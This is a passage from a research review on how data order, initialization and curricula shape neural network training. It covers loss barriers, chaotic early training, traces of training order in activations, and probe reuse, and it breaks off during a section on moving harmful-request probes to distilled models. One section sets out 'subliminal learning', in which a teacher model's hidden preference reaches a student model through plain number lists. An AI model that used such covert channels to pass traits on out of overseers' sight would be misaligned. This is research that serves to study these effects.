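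Data order can affect the outcome because training steps do not commute. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis explain in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that a step on batch A followed by a step on batch B can lead to different weights than the reverse. Suppose a weight starts at 0, batch A moves it halfway towards 1, and batch B moves it halfway towards −1. Training on A then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then −0.25, while B then A moves it to −0.5 and then 0.25. In this simple case, the gap would shrink if both runs then trained on identical batches. But a network's loss has many separate minima, and a small early gap can be enough for two runs to end up in different ones.

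### Loss barriers and shared early training

To find out whether two runs reached the same minimum, researchers mix their weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. The loss barrier between networks with weights $W$ and $W'$ is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha W+(1-\alpha)W'\big)-\alpha L(W)-(1-\alpha)L(W')\Big],$$

the largest rise above the losses of the two networks themselves. If there is almost no barrier, the networks lie in the same basin.

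A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently. For example, a network might be trained to return its input unchanged by multiplying it by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this perfectly, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero, so the barrier is high even though the two networks compute the same function.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained image classifiers for varying numbers of steps, copied them, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random image distortions. They then tested networks whose weights were mixtures of two copies' weights. When the copies shared only their starting weights, some mixtures did no better than guessing in every network but the smallest. When the copies also shared the first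 3% of training for a small network, ResNet-20, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50, the mixtures performed almost as well as the copies themselves. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two of the smaller networks with a full-length training run after the split, and got the same results. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a 110-layer network.

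Two such runs therefore reach the same basin when they share a short stretch of early training, but a shared initialization alone is not enough.

### How small a disturbance is enough

In Frankle's experiments, the copies saw different data at every step after the split, so the results do not show how large a disturbance it takes to separate two runs, or when it must occur. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, answered both questions by disturbing one copy once:

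1. Train a network up to a chosen step and copy it.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy. The change is either random in direction or follows the gradient of one extra batch, and its size is set relative to the starting weights.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same image distortions and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

At the very start of training, a change 0.01% the size of the starting weights reliably produced a large barrier between two ResNet-20 classifiers. Changing just one of about a million weights was enough, even though this disturbance was well below hardware rounding noise. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only changes as large as 10% of the starting weights still produced a barrier. Kwok and colleagues call the sensitive early period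 chaotic.

At initialization, the direction of the change made little difference, since random changes and changes along a batch gradient both produced high barriers. Later in training, networks were more stable to random changes than to gradient changes. Ordinary training noise acts along batch gradients, so testing only random changes would overstate how stable a network is.

Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks in four ways:

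| Measure | What it captures | Finding for ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Length of the difference between the two lists of weights | Larger distances went with higher barriers |
| Loss barrier | Whether the networks share a basin | High after early disturbances, low after most later ones |
| Loss barrier after reordering units | Whether the networks differ only in the numbering of their units | Not reduced by reordering |
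| Angular CKA | Angle whose cosine is the CKA of the last block's activations | Larger angles went with higher barriers |

The third result suggests that the disturbed copy did not simply learn the same units in a different order. But the reordering algorithm finds only an approximate best match, so a better match might still lower the barrier. The CKA result is stronger evidence of a real difference, because reordering units cannot change CKA. Some pairs without a barrier still had a CKA below 1, so the basin test can miss differences between networks. Kwok and colleagues think the networks in such pairs may treat individual examples differently.

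A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers after a disturbance at initialization. Training was less stable with Adam, the usual choice for language models. The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay, so their effects remain unclear.

These results complicate ranking initialization against data order. Near the start of training, the size of the disturbance had little effect on the final barrier. A run with a new data order may therefore end up far from the original because of the change itself, not because of the particular order. Only experiments that choose the order deliberately can test the effect of a particular order.

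### Small disturbances in language models

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, changed the data instead of the weights. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights 32 times, using eight seeds with four runs each. For each seed, they left one run unchanged and, in each of the other three, replaced one of the 256 sequences in a single batch. They made the replacement at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. Up to that step, runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical.

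By the end of training, the disturbed and undisturbed runs were 44.1% as far apart in weight space as runs with different seeds. But the loss barrier between them was only 3.0% of the barrier between seeds, and CKA showed no detectable difference between the conditions at any layer. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models still predicted the inserted passage better than models that had not seen it, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage at the end of training. A large distance between two models' weights is therefore weak evidence that they represent text differently.

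The disturbance came 2% of the way through training, after the period in which Kwok's image classifiers were most sensitive, so the low barrier fits Kwok's results. But Speck and Shepard did not test an earlier disturbance, so their experiment does not show whether GPT-2 has a similar chaotic phase.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that language models are sensitive to small changes mainly during short windows of training. A relative change of one part in 100,000 at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while the same change at step 4,000 altered none. Accuracy stayed at 56.0% in both cases. Each PIQA question has two options, so the change at step 2,000 must have corrected 14 answers and made 14 others wrong. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of the altered answers were close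 calls to begin with.

### What a shared initialization leaves behind

A trained network's weights still reflect its starting weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes four language models of 291 million weights, one for each combination of two seeds and two datasets. Embedding weights were clearly correlated between models with the same seed, even when the models had learned from different data. Models with the same data but different seeds developed similar attention features, but their weights showed no substantial correlation.

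This is expected if the starting weights fix the numbering of the units and the data determine much of what the units learn. Reordering the parts of one network can sometimes correct for different numbering, but this has had little success in larger transformers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found barrier-free paths between transformers with entirely different starting weights only on small datasets. On larger ones, such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, barriers remained even after an extensive search over orders of the attention heads. That search does not cover rotations of the residual stream, so the barriers do not prove that the models compute differently.

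### Preference transfer as a test of compatibility

Another way to compare two models is to test whether one can learn from subtle patterns in the other's output. In Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the pattern is a preference for an animal, hidden in lists of numbers. The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the teacher, to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, for example "dog".
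2. Let the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that is not a plain list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. Measure the probability that the student gives to "dog" on new prompts, and compare it with control students that learned from the numbers of a model without the preference.

Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this effect, called it subliminal learning. They found no transfer between models with independent initializations and offered a theoretical reason why a common starting point helps. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by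 about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. A student with different weights has a different matrix $J'$. The part of its step that comes from the teacher's fine-tuning is $\eta J'^\top J\Delta$, which may point in any direction relative to $\Delta$.

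The argument covers two copies of the same finished model, but not two models that shared only their random weights before pretraining, because those models' weights, and so their matrices, differ by the time fine-tuning begins. Tang and colleagues tested pairs of the second kind using Pythia-160M and related models from the PolyPythias suite.

Tang and colleagues first had to train new models to test the effect of starting weights alone. The suite includes models that were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their starting weights, but the saved checkpoints show that the original model's starting weights replaced the new ones between step 0 and step 1. The newly trained models have different starting weights and keep the original data order. The error does not undermine comparisons that rely on the runs in which both starting weights and data order vary, because those runs do have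 different starting weights.

They counted how many students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models:

| Teacher and student | Runs exceeding every control | Upper limit expected by chance | Median gain in these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 points |
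| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 points |

The chance limit is the share that would be exceeded only 5% of the time if the treated and control labels were shuffled randomly among students. All four conditions are above this limit, so transfer requires neither a shared initialization nor a shared data order. This contradicts what Cloud's negative results suggested.

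A shared initialization still helps in Pythia. For the dog preference, the average gain was 45 percentage points larger within the same model than between models that shared neither factor. Sharing the initialization accounted for about 7.5 of those points, while sharing the data order made no significant difference to the average gain. The slightly lower pooled figure of 16% for a shared data order is not good evidence that sharing it does harm, because the pooled percentages mix different animals and training settings. For the dog preference alone, the figure was higher with the same data order (28%) than when both factors differed (14%).

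A shared initialization probably helps because it leaves the two models' weights correlated, so the models respond more similarly to the same training text. Transfer without a shared initialization must happen some other way, and it may depend on the frequencies of the numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that only matched their frequencies, Pythia students of the same model kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. A student can learn a frequency pattern without sharing the teacher's coordinates, provided it has learned similar associations from its own training data. This explanation is less convincing for OLMo, another family of language models, in which students trained on the random draws kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer.

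Tang and colleagues tested OLMo models of about a billion weights, varying the training corpus instead of the data order. Sharing the initialization gave no detectable advantage. The share of runs exceeding every control was 86% for the same model, 37% for models that shared only the initialization, 48% for those that shared only the corpus, and 37% for those that shared neither. Some of these groups contained only three pairs of models, too few to detect a modest effect.

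### Reruns that were not the same model

Tang and colleagues also found that a small change in training can remove the compatibility that identical models have. They retrained Pythia-160M with its original initialization, data order and training software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changed the order in which numbers were added. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

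The mislabelled PolyPythias models were an accidental second test. They had the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M, but Adam's running averages of past gradients apparently still included a gradient computed from the discarded weights. By the end of training, these models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained with a different data order. Both cases fit the chaotic early phase that Kwok and colleagues describe.

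The labelling error may also affect *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which compared how much different kinds of text contribute to training and found that data order might matter somewhat more than initialization. The paper used PolyPythias models that were meant to vary one factor at a time. If these included the mislabelled ones, it compared models with the same initialization when it meant to compare models with different ones.

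### Why successful transfer is not sameness

Preference transfer is not a general measure of similarity. A similarity measure should be the same in both directions, but swapping teacher and student often changed the strength of transfer considerably, even between models of the same size and design. Transfer also occurred between models whose layers have different widths (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and Pythia and OLMo), so two models can be compatible in this test without having matching units.

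The result also depends on how the student learns. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, transfer occurred in all four Pythia conditions, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include one for the animal's name, so transfer depends less on matching weights. When students learned from number lists, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of the detailed tests used models with 160 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

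### Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times

Studying random variation takes less compute with fine-tuning, because all runs start from one pretrained model. Often the runs differ only in data order and in the starting weights of a small new output layer. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

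According to *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT models fine-tuned on the same task often lay in different basins, separated by loss barriers, and that models in the same basin generalized in similar ways. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, did not show these barriers. The post suggests that longer pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it.

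Kwok and colleagues later tested the effect of pretraining length within single models, with mixed results. Longer pretraining clearly helped a ResNet-50 classifier. They pretrained it on images from 100 classes, fine-tuned it on a different ten-class set, and found no measurable barrier after disturbances of up to 1% of the starting weights. The weights of the two copies still ended up about 40 units apart, whether the disturbance was 0.001% or 1%. Without pretraining, the same network developed large barriers.

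Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability in a one-billion-weight OLMo model fine-tuned on school mathematics. The researchers suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that small changes disrupt it more. They averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs, but the findings still count against a simple rule that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more predictable. The RoBERTa result may have another cause, since RoBERTa differs from BERT in more than training length.

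Barriers may also be a less useful measure of the differences between fine-tuned language models than between small image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues found that the barrier was closely related to the distance between the weights in ResNet-20, but had little or no correlation with it in the BERT runs.

Large differences in generalization also occur outside fine-tuning. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied initialization and data order separately and found that neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data. On inputs unlike the training data, both had about the same effect, and changing one of them could shift accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

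## Experiments that change the training order on purpose

Two random shuffles of the same data do not differ systematically, so comparing them cannot show what a particular order does. But developers do choose orders, and might save code, mathematics or safety text for the end of pretraining. To study the effects of such choices, experimenters set the order themselves and compare the resulting networks.

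Training order could matter in three ways. It could change performance (how accurate the finished network is), leave a trace in the finished network that shows what it learned when, or change the mechanism the network uses to compute its answers. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a network may keep a faint trace of the order that plays no part in its answers, and two equally accurate networks may use different mechanisms.

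### Reversed task order

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, for ten epochs each, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Without this shared phase, the comparison would mostly reflect which digits each network had seen last, because networks tend to forget an earlier task when learning a new one.

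Mutlu measured the remaining difference with a history score,

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv}} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc}}}{2},$$

where the two CKA values compare the networks at their second convolutional layer and at the layer of 128 units that follows it. A score of 0 means that CKA detects no difference.

During the first 10,000 shared updates, the two networks in 16 of 20 pairs reached accuracies of at least 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their average history score at that point was 0.139, and they gave different answers on about 3% of images. Mutlu then trained five pairs for 50,000 shared updates, more than ten times as many as in the two separate phases combined. The score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000, although with five pairs the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

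| Experiment | Pairs | History score |
|---|---|---|
| Digit groups reversed, at matched accuracy | 16 | 0.139 |
| Digit groups reversed, after 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits reversed, at matched accuracy | 5 | 0.162 |
| ReLU with a lower learning rate, after 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.155 |
| LeakyReLU with the same lower learning rate, after 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.115 |

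The rotated-digits experiment tests whether the difference arises only because the two tasks have different labels. Both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. The history score was about as high as before, so the effect does not require different labels.

The last two rows test a possible cause. A ReLU unit receives no gradient while its input is negative, so a unit that the first task has switched off may be hard to change later. LeakyReLU passes on a small fraction of each negative input, so the gradient never falls to zero. Using it lowered the score in all five pairs, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The learning rate seems to matter about as much. Mutlu lowered it from 0.05 to 0.04 because LeakyReLU training was unstable at 0.05, and the ReLU networks' score was 0.190 at 0.05 and 0.155 at 0.04.

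Mutlu also trained new linear probes to recognise digits from the layer of 128 units. With 25 labelled examples per digit, probes on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 1.0 point more accurate on average. The advantage shrank to 0.6 points with 50 examples and 0.1 points with 500, when the two training histories were practically equivalent. Both kinds of network therefore contain the same information about the digits, though extracting it from one kind may take slightly more labelled data. Each network had its own probes, so this test does not measure whether a probe trained on one network would work on another.

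### The missing baseline

A history score of 0.139 is hard to interpret because Mutlu reports no baseline for it. Training was set up to be deterministic, so two runs with the same task order and the same shuffling should score 0. A more useful baseline would be pairs of runs that learn the tasks in the same order but with different shuffling within each task. If those pairs also scored about 0.14, reversing the tasks would have no effect on the score beyond that of reshuffling.

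This is a realistic possibility. Kwok and colleagues found that even a tiny disturbance at the start of training can leave two image classifiers in different basins, and tends to lower the CKA between them. Reversing the tasks is a far bigger disturbance, and it begins with the first batch. Mutlu's result is good evidence that long shared training does not erase an early difference in these networks, but it does not yet show that task order matters more than any other early difference would.

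The result may also not hold for larger networks or for datasets harder than MNIST. Mutlu's networks had only two convolutional layers and used no normalization or weight decay. Weight decay brought the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues into agreement, so it might also reduce the difference here.

*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) suggests why the difference lasts. It studies small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. One twin learned task A and then C, while the other learned B and then C. After training on C, the quantities that affect the loss had converged to the same values in both twins, but those that do not affect it still differed and so preserved a record of the first task. The two-layer linear networks described earlier behave the same way under gradient flow.

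In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) provide a seed baseline for outputs instead of activations. They trained small language models on 96 artificial languages that differ in word order. Some models saw the sentences in shuffled order, while others followed a curriculum that moved from three-word sentences to eight-word ones. For each type of model, the researchers scored how well it predicted each of the 96 languages, then correlated these sets of scores between models.

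Curriculum and shuffled models generally agreed less with each other than models that differed only in their seed. For LSTM networks, the correlation between curriculum and shuffled models was 0.04 on sentences as short as those in training. Some of this difference may come from the mixture of sentences late in training, which the curriculum also changed. Three quarters of the sentences in its final stage had eight words, compared with a sixth in the shuffled data.

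### Traces of when a model learned something

Mutlu's score requires two networks, so it can't reveal task order in a single one. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in Memory* that one model's activations can reveal the order in which it learned facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, in six stages. Each stage trained it on facts about a different group of famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced every name with a random alias such as "sjdhf" so that the model could not draw on facts from its earlier training.

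They then looked for a direction in activation space that reflects the order of the stages:

1. Ask the model about every alias with a question it never saw in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and record the activations at one layer and one token.
2. Average the activations over all aliases from the same stage. This gives six averages, $c_1$ to $c_6$.
3. Subtract $c_6$ from $c_1$.
4. Repeat this for two fine-tuning runs and four different questions, and average the eight differences. The result is the recency direction.
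5. Project all six averages onto this direction.

The procedure separates the first and last stages by design, but it does not guarantee that the four stages between them fall in the right order. All six lined up in the order of training, both in the two runs used to compute the direction and in two other runs. A direction computed only from stages 5 and 6 also put the earlier stages in order. Directions computed from stages 1 and 2, or from stages 2 and 3, misplaced a few neighbouring stages.

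Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained linear probes, because averages can line up even when the individual activations overlap heavily. A probe trained to distinguish first-stage aliases from last-stage ones was about 90% accurate on aliases it had not seen. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start of fine-tuning, accuracy dropped to chance (50%). The probes therefore detect training order rather than some difference between the groups of people.

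The trace is a small part of the activations. The plane that best shows the differences between the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the total variance, so a difference of this kind between two models would barely change their CKA score.

### What the recency direction measures

The researchers added a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier six, to test whether the direction reflects when the model first saw an alias or when it last saw it. The repeated group moved to the most recent end, which rules out first exposure. Groups that had originally followed it sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of 5, its average also moved further towards the recent end.

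Recency alone does not explain the trace either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model for another 30 epochs on all the data mixed together, so that it had seen every group equally recently. The six averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order, and probes still separated the first stage from the last about 63% of the time. Most of the decline came in the first few epochs. The researchers suggest that training does not remove the distinction because it does not interfere with the training objective, which is similar to the explanation for the recurrent networks. Like those networks, the model was trained without weight decay.

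The 63% comes from new probes trained at each checkpoint, and an old probe might have done worse.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probes were only detecting greater confidence about recently learned facts, or larger activations for them, and found that these differences left most of the signal unexplained. They selected examples from early and late stages so that six statistics of the activations had similar distributions in both. At eight of the ten token positions they examined, this lowered the probes' accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. Matching seven statistics of the model's output scores gave much the same result. Measures of confidence over longer stretches of text explained a few percentage points at most positions.

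The model can also learn to use the trace. After a two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to say which stage it had learned an alias in, and it was right for 79.8% of new aliases. They do not claim that models use this information without such training, so the experiment is evidence that training order leaves a readable trace, but not that it changes the model's mechanism.

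The recency directions of different fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, even though the runs used different aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model that all the runs started from. They would not expect the directions to be parallel in models trained from scratch on different data. A probe for recency might therefore work on several successors of one model, but there is little reason to expect it to work on a replicate.

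### Traces of order in ordinary pretraining

Ordinary pretraining on shuffled text leaves a much fainter trace of the training order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace in language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers have published the order of the training data. Models tend to remember recent text better, so a model should give slightly higher probability to passages that came later in training.

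The correlation was between 0.001 and 0.1, which is far too small to tell when the model saw a single passage in training. But over a million passages, chance produces correlations of only about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times what chance would produce. An independently trained Pythia model, which had seen nearly the same text in a different order, showed almost no correlation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. They also found that one widely used Pythia model had almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states. Their method uses only the model's output probabilities, so it does not show where in the activations the order is recorded.

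A difference in method could explain why the two studies of traces seem to disagree about single training examples. In a variant of the six-stage experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on every person in both of two stages, but used different questions in each. Probes identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. A probe classifies each example separately, whereas a correlation over a million passages can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them.

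### Curricula and performance

Most studies of curricula test only whether they improve performance. Even the order of a few separate tasks can affect performance. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) found that networks did better on average when consecutive tasks were dissimilar.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest comparisons of training orders for language models. They trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of text. They ranked the texts by six measures of difficulty, including readability, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. In the better settings, models that moved from easy to hard text matched the shuffled baseline's best accuracy in 18% to 45% fewer steps. With strict sorting, the lead was largest early in training and mostly narrowed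 by the end. Models that began with a curriculum and continued on shuffled text kept an advantage of up to 3.5%.

A curriculum can help by selecting data as well as by ordering it. If a model peaks before it reaches the hardest texts, it has in effect trained on a cleaner selection of data. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three settings where accuracy had peaked early. In each, they shuffled all the text the model had seen up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary shuffled baseline but did worse than the models that had seen the same text in curriculum order. Selection therefore accounts for part of the benefit and order for the rest, although using the ordered run's best checkpoint as the cut-off gives that run a slight advantage.

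The accuracy figures are also rough, because a model of this size did no better than guessing on three of the eight benchmarks in the average. The study did not examine activations, so it does not show whether the ordered and shuffled models worked differently inside.

### The same training phases under different orders

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) looked at the models' weights as well as their performance. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens each. Every model saw the same fixed blocks of text, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They also trained models with a billion weights, but only with the text shuffled or sorted by verb variety.

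To compare how training progressed, they sorted checkpoints into five phases based on statistics of the model's weights, using a method from van der Wal and colleagues. The runs went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each.

This finding has several limitations. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the phases only to the smallest models, with 14 million weights. Their statistics, such as the average size of the weights, don't measure which features a network has learned, so two networks could pass through identical phases and end up with quite different representations. All runs also shared a learning-rate schedule, which probably shapes such statistics regardless of the training order.

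Training order had the clearest effects in small models. Shuffled training gave noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million weights. In models of up to 160 million, the output layer's strength also became concentrated in fewer directions late in shuffled training, while the loss got worse. This mostly did not happen with the curricula. At 410 million weights, these differences were small.

Accuracy on grammar followed a less regular pattern. The tests ask a model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing gives 50%:

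| Test | Order | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "what" or "who" as the object | Verb variety | 54.6% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| | Shuffled | 42.4% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Phrases such as "at most" | Word frequency | 35.5% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
| | Shuffled | 61.9% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| "Only" with words such as "ever" | Word frequency | 58.9% | 26.6% | 71.7% | 64.0% |
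| | Shuffled | 61.3% | 60.8% | 54.4% | 78.7% |

The gap on the first test closes as models grow, but the gap on the last test changes direction twice and is still almost 15 points at the largest model size. Elgaar and Amiri used three seeds per order only for models with 14 and 31 million weights, so some of the differences in larger models may come from the seed.

They also ran the verb-variety order backwards in a model with 31 million weights. This model lost much of the accuracy advantage of the forward order, so the direction of the sorting matters. But sorting by any of these scores also changes when the model trains on each source. The word-frequency order, for example, puts much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of word difficulty from the effect of text type.

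### Early training on other data

Harwani and Zheng (2026) asked in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* whether early training on one kind of data makes it harder to learn another kind later, an effect they call primacy bias. In their first experiments, they trained simple networks on either an ordinary image classification task or images with random labels, then trained both groups for much longer, mainly on the ordinary task. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained less accurate, but the gap almost disappeared in wide networks.

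The harm to the narrow networks persisted even though they had forgotten most of the random labels by the end. To find out why, Harwani and Zheng listed the most active units after the first phase and again at the end. Narrow networks reused many of the same units for the new task, generally more than wide networks did. This is some evidence that early data affects which units a network uses later, and therefore the mechanism it uses. However, this is only a correlation across widths, and it became less reliable when the researchers looked at only the very most active units.

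The effect persisted across language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish had a higher final loss on English than models that started with English. In the second half, all models trained on three parts English to one part other data.

The amount of English is a serious confound, because English made up 87.5% of training steps for the models that started with it and only 37.5% for the others. Training was also very short. The largest model trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, while the 410-million-weight models of Elgaar and Amiri trained on about 730 tokens per weight. With so little training, the models that started with other data may simply have needed more English. Harwani and Zheng argue that each phase was long enough for the loss to level off, but a clean test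 of order would give both groups the same total amount of each kind of text.

The proposed remedy has the same problem. It replaces 30% of all updates with English text from the later phase, which lowered the English loss but also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%. These experiments therefore show that the data schedule affects performance, but not how much of the effect comes from order.

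### An order that decides whether a network generalizes

The most direct evidence that order can change a mechanism comes from modular addition, the remainder task described earlier. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 9973. All of them started from the same weights and saw the same 300,000 pairs of numbers in every epoch, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Only the order differed:

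| Order of the examples | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% correct after 487 epochs |
| One random order, repeated in every epoch | 99.5% correct after 659 epochs |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% correct after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% correct after 5,000 epochs, the level of guessing |

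The network with a new order in every epoch memorized its training examples but did not learn the general rule. Such networks sometimes generalize long after they memorize their data, so this one might have done so with more training.

Both successful networks added numbers by placing them around circles, but the circles had different numbers of turns (the $k$ of the earlier example). In the sorted run, the strongest circle from the third epoch on had 101 turns. In the run with the repeated random order, a circle with 2,205 turns was strongest early on, and one with 3,234 turns later overtook it. The two runs had the same starting weights and training pairs, so the order must account for the difference.

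The number 101 results from the sorting. Neighbouring first numbers in the sorted list usually differ by 99. On a circle with 101 turns, a step of 99 covers 99 × 101 / 9973 = 1.003 turns, so it ends almost where it began. Each batch therefore contains first numbers that lie close together on this circle. LeDoux found the same 101 turns with six different seeds, each with its own starting weights and selection of pairs.

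LeDoux explains the power of a repeated order by the way training steps interact. Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ takes a step of size $\eta$ on batch A and then one on batch B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two gradients at $\theta$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The network ends up at approximately

$$\theta - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A.$$

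If B comes first, the last term is $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$ instead, so the two orders differ by $\eta^2(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$. With a new order in every epoch, these small differences point in changing directions and mostly cancel, but with a repeated order they can add up. For example, 10,000 terms of equal size add up to 10,000 times one term if they all point in the same direction, but only about 100 times one term if their directions are random.

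Repeating an order also keeps the same examples together in each batch, so the experiment tests the make-up of the batches as well as their sequence. LeDoux also tested the four orders unequally, using six seeds for each of the two successful orders and only one for each of the other two. Of the 12 runs with the successful orders, 11 generalized within 700 epochs.

The effect was much weaker when the training data covered more of the problem. For addition modulo 97, with 26.5% of all pairs in the training set, the network with a new order in every epoch also generalized, and the networks with a repeated order did so only about 20% faster. Language model pretraining usually makes about one pass through the data, so the effect of a repeated order has little chance to build up.

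## Tests of reusing probes, steering vectors and dictionaries on another model

A high CKA score is weak evidence that a probe, steering vector or dictionary made for one model will work on another, because CKA ignores rotation. The direct test is to run the tool on the second model and measure how well it works. The results are very different for successors of the first model than for independently trained models.

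### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* covers four base models and two successors of each. One is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

The probes detect harmful requests and were trained on prompts from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words, as in the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" The study scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and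 the study also measured the angle by which it had rotated in each successor.

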